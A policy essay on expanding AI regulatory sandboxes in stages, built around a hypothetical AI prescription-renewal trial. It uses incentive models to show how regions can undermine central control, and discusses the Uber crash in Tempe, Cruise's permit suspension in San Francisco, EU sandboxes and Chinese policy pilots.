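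**Adversaries** have more to gain from a national system than from a trial. Suppose a trick for producing false renewals costs €50,000 to develop, and each false renewal earns €100. If the trick worked for 5 percent of the 4,000 renewals in the trial, it would earn €20,000, so a criminal wouldn't bother. At the same rate, it would earn €50 million from 10 million renewals. A trial may therefore see no fraud only because it is too small to make fraud profitable.

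**Model updates** continue after the trial. If the developer releases a new version every three months and a full evaluation takes four months, each evaluation will finish after the version it tested has been replaced. For a national launch, the regulator therefore needs to approve the procedure for testing and reversing updates as well as the first version. AI Airlock recommended similar update plans.

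Systems that look independent can share a fault. Suppose five companies each handle a fifth of the renewals, but four of them rent the same underlying model. One fault in that model could affect 80 percent of renewals, or 8 million a year. The regulator might also mistake agreement among the four systems for proof that they were right.

Stopping the software also becomes harder once it is used nationwide. In the trial, doctors could handle the 50 daily renewals themselves in under two hours, at two minutes each. Across the country there would be about 27,000 a day, which would occupy about 115 doctors full time. A country can find that many if clinics keep some doctors' time free. But the clinics that gain most from the software are probably those that were already short of doctors.

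### A staged expansion

The regulator can deal with many of these changes one at a time by enlarging the trial in steps. How large each step should be depends partly on how much harm the previous one could have missed. As before, *n* independent renewals without a fatal error leave an upper limit of about 3 ÷ *n* on the fatal error rate. If the next stage is *k* times as large, the average number of fatal errors at that limit is:

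*k* × *n* × (3 ÷ *n*) = 3*k*

A fivefold expansion could therefore lead to about 15 fatal errors, and a doubling to about six, without contradicting the earlier results. These are cautious upper figures, and the regulator would stop the expansion long before 15 deaths, but they show that the growth factor matters more than the size of the stage.

The first step needs extra caution because the trial's 4,000 renewals count as only about 800 independent ones. For an expansion to 20,000 renewals, the upper figure is therefore 20,000 × 3 ÷ 800, or 75 fatal errors. The regulator should either take a smaller first step or have pharmacists check every renewal with particular care until more clinics have reported.

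Going from 4,000 renewals to 10 million takes five stages if each stage is at most five times as large as the one before, or 12 if the regulator only doubles the number each time. At six months per stage, the faster schedule takes two and a half years and the slower one takes six, so patients who would benefit wait longer. The following plan uses the faster schedule and introduces one main change at each stage. Its thresholds are examples.

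| Stage | Renewals | What is new | Test before the next stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20,000 | Ordinary clinics, chosen by lot, without trial staff | Patients still gain at least 2 points, and pharmacists catch at least 90 percent of planted errors |
| 2 | 100,000 | More regions and groups of patients that the trial excluded | No group has more than twice the average rate of serious errors |
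| 3 | 500,000 | A model update, and paid specialists who attack the system | The new version passes the stored cases, the company can restore the old one within an hour, and the attackers obtain no false renewals |
| 4 | 2.5 million | A second company with a different underlying model | The regulator switches off one system without warning, and clinics still issue urgent prescriptions that day |
| 5 | 10 million | The whole country | Results stay within the limits for two years, or the exemption lapses |

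If the system fails a test, the regulator should return the trial to the previous stage or stop it, depending on how dangerous the fault is. Only pausing expansion would leave current patients exposed to the fault. If the company corrects the fault, the system repeats the stage it failed with new cases, because passing the old ones might only show that the engineers had studied them.

Each stage also has to last long enough for harm to appear. Some drugs require regular blood tests, and the damage from skipping them may take eight months to show. With six-month stages, five times as many patients would be using the system before the first warning. For those drugs, the regulator could keep requiring a doctor's signature for longer while the rest of the programme expands.

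The first four stages still need a waiver, or a law that applies only to the clinics in the programme. Before the fifth stage, parliament should decide whether to adopt a new rule. By then, the regulator can tell it how the system performed in ordinary clinics, after an update and during a sudden shutdown. The rule could apply to every company that meets the same tests and have an expiry date, so that parliament has to review the results again.

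## When local discretion undermines central control

A staged expansion works only if the regions stop the trial when the system fails a test. By then a region may have promised its voters shorter waits, and the company may employ 200 people there. The region can keep the trial going without openly defying the ministry, for example by recording wrong doses as clerical corrections or taking three months to answer a letter.

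### Who gains and who bears the harm

Suppose a region is considering a trial of an AI agent that orders medicines for hospitals. The trial would bring the region jobs and faster service worth €5 million. But a faulty agent could empty the stocks of wholesalers that serve the whole country, and the expected harm is €8 million. Only 30 percent of that harm, or €2.4 million, would fall within the region.

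For the region: 5 − 2.4 = a gain of €2.6 million

For the country: 5 − 8 = a loss of €3 million

The region approves the trial. Its officials may be honest and competent, and their figures may be correct. They would refuse only if more than 62.5 percent of the harm (5 ÷ 8) fell on their own region.

The same reasoning can lead a host region to block a worthwhile trial. Suppose another trial would show how pharmacists can catch an AI system's errors. Every region could use the findings, for a total gain of €8 million, of which the host would get €2.4 million. The expected harm is €5 million, all of it to the host's patients.

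| € million | Agent that orders medicines | Trial of pharmacists' checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gain for the host | 5 | 2.4 |
| Gain elsewhere | 0 | 5.6 |
| Harm to the host | 2.4 | 5 |
| Harm elsewhere | 5.6 | 0 |
| Host's balance | +2.6 | −2.6 |
| Country's balance | −3 | +3 |
| Host's decision | Approves | Refuses |

A ministry with a veto could prevent the first mistake but not the second. The pharmacists' trial will happen only if somebody pays the host more than €2.6 million. The other regions could pay €3 million between them and still gain overall.

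### Why regions wait for each other

Economists have studied the second mistake for decades. In 1932 the American judge Louis Brandeis praised federal systems because one state can try something new without risk to the others. *Risk Taking and Reelection* (Rose-Ackerman, 1980) showed why states might not volunteer. Politicians who want re-election have good reason to leave risky experiments to other states, because they can copy the successes without losing votes over the failures.

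Suppose two regions can each run a trial with a 30 percent chance of success. Success is worth €10 million that year and another €10 million the next. Failure costs €8 million, after which the region returns to the old rule. A region that waits can copy its neighbour's success in the second year. Each region's expected gain is then:

| | Neighbour runs a trial | Neighbour waits |
| --- | --- | --- |
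| Region runs a trial | €2.5 million | €0.4 million |
| Region waits | €3 million | 0 |

The region does better by waiting if its neighbour runs a trial, so only one of them runs one, and the two gain €3.4 million between them. They would have gained €5 million if both had run trials, because two attempts are more likely to produce a success.

The example simplifies the set-up in Cai and Treisman's *Political decentralization and policy experimentation* (2007). They find that local governments usually experiment too little and national governments too much. A national candidate can win without carrying every district, and so can place the riskiest experiments among the other side's supporters. But when experiments harm other places, central control reduces their number and leaves the country better off.

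Cai and Treisman also find that uncoordinated local governments may all try the same promising idea, while a central government would spread its attempts across different ideas. This conflicts with the usual claim that local choice brings variety. *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?* (Strumpf, 2002) is closer to that claim, because in its model a local government can learn more from a unique experiment than from repeating its neighbour's.

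Callander and Harstad (2013), in *Experimentation in Federal Systems*, give another reason why regions' trials may differ in unhelpful ways. In their model, two regions choose whether to experiment and what to try. Each may deliberately pick a version that suits its neighbour badly, so that the neighbour can't just wait and copy it. For instance, a region might build its prescription trial around a records system that nobody else uses.

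They then let a central government choose one region's policy for everybody after the experiments. This sets up a tournament, because each region wants its own version to win. Let *p* be the chance of success, *k* the cost of experimenting and *D* the extra cost to a region of living with its neighbour's version, all measured so that a success is worth 1. When the regions' positions are symmetrical, both experiment if:

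- *D* ≥ (*k* − *p*(1 − *p*)) ÷ *p*², when each region keeps control
- *D* ≥ (*k* − *p*(1 − *p*)) ÷ (*p*/2), when the centre later picks one policy

The prospect of a national decision encourages experiments that are unlikely to succeed more than those that are likely to. If an experiment costs 0.25 and has a 30 percent chance of success, the tournament lowers the threshold from 0.44 to 0.27, which makes the regions readier to experiment. If the chance is 70 percent, the tournament raises the threshold from 0.08 to 0.11, because the neighbour will probably succeed too and a region that succeeds may still have to give up its own version.

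These results follow from assumptions about politicians and don't describe any actual sandbox. The models also leave out the most important reward for hosting an AI trial, which is that the company may settle in the region. A neighbouring region can copy the rule later but may not get the company, so regions have a reason to go first and perhaps to move too fast.

### The conditions for failure

Seven conditions make it likely that a local authority will escape effective control.

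| Condition | How control fails | In the prescription trial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The host gains while others bear the harm | The host approves trials that cost the country more than they bring in | Criminals sell false renewals in the next region |
| The host knows more than the centre and reports on itself | The centre acts on a picture that the host has drawn | The region leaves near misses out of its monthly report |
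| Places compete for companies | Each one relaxes its terms for fear of losing the company | Another region offers to check one renewal in 50 instead of one in ten |
| The mandate is vague | The host can defend almost any decision as compliant | The ministry asks for "appropriate" checks |
| Supervisors differ in skill and number | The same rule has force in one place and is a formality in another | Only one region employs anyone who can read an agent's logs |
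| Effects cross the boundary | The host can't contain a fault even if it wants to | The agent corrupts a drug database that all the regions share |
| Early users and investors make withdrawal costly | The host continues because stopping has become too expensive | The clinics have let the doctors who signed renewals go |

The conditions reinforce each other. A ministry's veto should stop the trial that would cause €8 million in harm. But if the region supplies the estimate and puts the harm at €4 million, the ministry sees a net gain of €1 million and lets the trial go ahead. A region that is trying to attract a company could use a vague mandate to avoid inspections, though an honest region with skilled staff could make good use of it.

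Withdrawing from a trial becomes more expensive as the trial goes on. Suppose that after a year the region's gain from the ordering agent has shrunk from €5 million to €1 million, while the local harm is still €2.4 million. The region now loses €1.4 million a year. If closing the trial would cost €2 million in new staff and broken contracts, the region may well put off the decision year after year.

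### Arizona and Uber

In August 2015 Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, ordered state agencies to support the testing of self-driving vehicles. A licensed person had to monitor each vehicle, and the transport department could add its own rules, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Support for Autonomous Vehicle (AV) Testing and Operation*. The governor also set up an oversight committee. The Arizona Department of Transportation described its task as advising public bodies on how best to advance the tests. The committee first met a year later, and the Phoenix New Times found that it had met once, or perhaps twice.

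Uber moved some of its test vehicles to Arizona in 2016 after rejecting California's demand for a special licence, the Arizona Daily Star reports. The Arizona Department of Transportation's *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016) promoted the state as ideal partly because it required no special permits. The department hoped that even more companies would come.

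On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. Using the car's data, the National Transportation Safety Board found that the car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the car discarded the record of her movement, so it could not predict where she was going.

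The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second, to avoid sudden stops after false alarms, and to leave the emergency to the human operator. It did not alert her during that second. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving. The operator had looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, and was watching a video on a mobile device, according to Fortune (2019). Less than five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one. Its testing unit had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan.

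The board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate safety culture and the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight among the contributing factors.

An official could have found the fault before the tests began by asking what the car did when someone crossed in the middle of a block. The usual statistics would not have revealed it. Uber's fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times. In the 18 months before the crash, its cars had 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, but in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. A licence might not have been enough either, since Uber was also testing in San Francisco by then.

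The case is good evidence of what competition and a vague mandate can do, but weaker evidence of a state undermining central control, because there was little federal control to undermine. The harm also fell inside Arizona, and the incentive calculation assumes that a host fully counts harm to its own residents. But a governor may get credit for a new employer and lose few votes over a danger that nobody has noticed yet.

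The governor suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, an order he had signed earlier that month already required a company to submit a written statement before running cars with nobody inside, and provided for suspending or revoking permission if the company broke the law. A 2021 law turned much of that order into statute, according to the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating in the State of Arizona*. A company itself states that its vehicle meets the requirements. The board had wanted the state to go further, with a plan for dealing with inattentive operators and a group of experts to judge each application before the state gave permission.

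Uber changed its software too. The car now keeps the record of an object's movement when it reclassifies the object, and brakes hard even if it can only soften a collision. Uber claimed to the board that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. The board asked the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, to require safety assessments from companies that test such systems. In 2021, NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes, which helps it learn from accidents but doesn't check whether a system is safe before its first crash.

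### San Francisco and Cruise

San Francisco's city government was more cautious about driverless cars than California's state regulators. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether a car may drive itself, and its Public Utilities Commission decides whether the operator may charge passengers. The city cannot refuse either permit. In 2023 its transport agencies and fire department told the commission that driverless cars were stopping in traffic, delaying buses and getting in the way of fire crews. The commission still voted three to one on 10 August to let Cruise and Waymo sell driverless rides throughout the city at all hours.

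Eight days later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet. Then, on 2 October, a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, saying that the cars were not safe for public use and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise replied that it had shown officials the full video. In November 2024 it admitted in a criminal case that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000.

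The city had complained mainly about obstruction and had not predicted this accident, so the crash doesn't prove that its assessment of the risk was right. But its bus drivers and fire crews were watching the cars fail every day, and the commission could grant the expansion without first settling their complaints. A city veto might have gone too far, because any city could then shut out a service the rest of the state wanted. The commission could instead have capped the number of cars until Cruise had shown the fire department that the problem was solved.

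General Motors, Cruise's owner, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. A California law passed that year, Assembly Bill 1777, allows police from July 2026 to issue a notice to a company when its driverless car breaks a traffic rule. It also lets emergency services order cars out of an area. The law gives local crews some power over individual incidents, but it does not give cities a say over permits.

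### Jurisdiction shopping

Uber's move to Arizona is a real case of jurisdiction shopping. The company objected to a licence requirement, and Arizona advertised that it had none. Arizona had other attractions, including its weather, and GBH (2018) reports that its governor had courted the company. But Uber moved straight after the licence dispute, so the requirement very likely influenced its decision.

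This kind of competition can leave every region worse off. Suppose two regions have an even chance of winning a company worth €5 million, and the company's trial would cause €1 million of local harm unless it is audited. If both regions require the audit, each can expect €2.5 million. If only one drops it, that region wins the company and gains €4 million net of the harm. The other region then drops its audit too, and each can expect only €2 million.

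The same fear about the EU's AI sandboxes is so far only a prediction. Marcelin warns that some authorities will have more resources than others and that companies might choose the less stringent ones. But in August 2025 only Spain had a sandbox in operation, so companies could not yet choose between countries. Mutual recognition gives them more reason to choose a lenient country, because participating in its sandbox has the same legal effects as participating in a strict country's.

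Other features of the EU scheme make choosing a lax authority less attractive. The company gets no general exemption and no presumption of conformity, so an assessor who finds the authority's report thin can ask for more tests. But the company would still have been protected from fines, which may be enough for some companies.

When more sandboxes open, it will be difficult to tell from application figures whether companies are shopping for the weakest supervisor. A company may apply in another country because the authority there answers letters and employs good engineers. Better evidence would be companies that one authority had turned down and another had accepted on easier terms, or assessors repeatedly having to redo tests from certain countries.

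Companies have more to gain from shopping for a lenient regulator among American states, because Utah and Texas can waive state rules. The roughly 40 new proposals in Utah don't prove that companies were shopping, since few states offer such waivers and a company that wants one has to go where it exists. Each waiver also covers only state law, so a company that finds a lenient state gains access only to that state's customers. The company might still use its trial results to persuade another state, which should then ask how strictly the first state supervised the trial.

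### Too much pressure from the centre

A central government that distrusts local discretion may order trials and set targets for them. China's recent experience suggests that officials will then run trials, but that these may not be useful.

Abbey Heffer and Gunter Schubert analysed more than 3,000 regulations that ten Chinese cities issued between 2010 and 2019 for *Policy Experimentation under Pressure in Contemporary China*. The share of regulations that authorised, called for or built on experiments tended to rise in nine of the cities and fell slightly in the tenth. Incentives had changed because the leadership under Xi Jinping had begun to punish "inaction". Before 2012, an official who tried nothing new might miss a reward, but under Xi the same official risked a bad evaluation or a stalled career.

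Heffer and Schubert then studied two cities. Foshan hired foreigners as government employees to attract investment, and asked for approval only after the project was under way. The commerce ministry held it up as an example in 2014, and several of the officials involved won promotion. The careers of most of those still involved later stalled when no further results or new experiments followed. Ganzhou was more careful. It asked the central government first, and borrowed a tax incentive that China already used in its western regions.

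Neither experiment gave national policy anything genuinely new, and Heffer and Schubert conclude that the quality of experiments may have declined even if the quantity has not. Xi complained in 2021 of "show-style" experimentation. Heffer and Schubert acknowledge that their evidence is thin, because two cities can't represent China and a corruption case made Ganzhou's officials unwilling to talk. The count of regulations also needs careful interpretation, because if officials have to show that they are experimenting, some will presumably call an ordinary measure a pilot.

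A ministry that demanded one AI trial a year from every region could expect a similar response. Officials would be safest choosing software that summarises meetings, since it can hardly fail and raises no difficult legal question. The EU's requirement that member states have a national sandbox by August 2027 carries a milder form of this risk, because a country can meet the deadline with an office and an application form.

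China's rural reform zones are the best counterexample. They have worked under increasingly formal rules since 2010, and officials from more than 20 central bodies meet regularly to set objectives and discuss each site's tasks. *Institutionalized trial and error* reports that the zones launched 226 projects between 2010 and 2019, and that 144, or 64 percent, directly affected national or provincial legislation. This shows that the government used the results, though not that the resulting laws were good. Some projects may have tested reforms that the centre already wanted.

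The difference probably lies in what the centre controls. Local officials have a reason to run informative trials when the centre sets a procedure for choosing, checking and using them, but a demand for more trials encourages easy ones. Song and Li (2023), in *How are policy pilots managed?*, make a related distinction between a pilot's goals, which they argue should be clear, and its means. Uncertainty about the means can make a government hesitate to expand a pilot, but also leaves room to adapt to local conditions. Song and Li also cite research finding that governments may use pilots as "smoke screens" when they do not really intend to solve a problem.

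A mandate is dangerously vague if it doesn't specify the safety duties, but leaving open how to organise the work does little harm and may do good.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it corrects | Where it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Central power to stop a trial | Harm beyond the host's borders; a host that finds stopping too expensive | The centre doesn't know about the fault |
| Common minimum rules | Competition through leniency; vague safety duties | The risk is new, or the host lacks the skill to apply the rule |
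| Outside audits | Self-reporting; unequal capacity | The host chooses the auditor, or the audit comes too late |
| Public register | Hidden refusals, incidents and changes to the terms | Nobody is obliged to act on it |
| Assigned sites | Competition for companies; a bias towards favourable places | An unwilling host supervises badly |
| Local liability | Harm that the host would otherwise ignore | The host can't pay, or refuses every risky trial |

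The central ministry needs the power to stop a trial when a fault can spread beyond the host region. California's DMV took Cruise's driverless cars off the road with a single decision, but it did so 22 days after the accident. In 22 days, the prescription system would issue 1,100 renewals at 50 a day. The ministry therefore needs direct access to the logs and incident reports, so that it doesn't have to wait for the region's summary. The power to stop trials doesn't allow the ministry to start a useful trial that a region has refused.

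**Common minimum rules** keep the two regions from both dropping the audit. If every region must require the audit, neither can attract the company by dropping it, and each can again expect €2.5 million. Regions should be free to add safeguards. The common rules should also be few enough for the weakest authority to apply. Requiring a test of an agent's permissions achieves little in a region where nobody knows how to do it, unless the ministry sends someone who does.

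**Outside audits** address both that lack of skill and the problem of hosts reporting on themselves. The ministry should choose and pay the auditors, and some visits should be unannounced. The most useful visit is probably the one before the trial starts, because even a thorough investigation, like the NTSB's in Tempe, can come only after someone has died.

A public register would cost little and make jurisdiction shopping much easier to see. For each trial, it should give the company, the place, the model version, the rules lifted, the limits and any serious incident. It should also record refused and withdrawn applications, with trade secrets removed. If one region rejects the prescription company for refusing to share its logs, the next region can ask about them. Arizona now publishes the names of companies that have submitted to test there, but these reveal little about the terms.

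**Local liability** directly changes a region's incentive to host a trial. If the region had to pay for half of the €5.6 million of harm that its ordering agent caused elsewhere, it would expect to lose €0.2 million overall and would refuse the trial. But the harm is hard to quantify and to trace to one trial, and a poor region might be unable to pay. Liability also gives a region no more reason to host the trial of pharmacists' checks, because the host already bears all the harm. To create that incentive, the other regions would have to pay the host for what they learn.

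With **assigned sites**, the ministry decides where the trial goes, so regions can't compete for companies by relaxing their terms. Assignment also counters the preference for richer places that Wang and Yang found in China. But a region that never wanted the trial may give it to its least experienced official and report whatever the ministry hopes to hear. The ministry could avoid this by asking which regions are willing to host the trial on the common terms and drawing lots among them.
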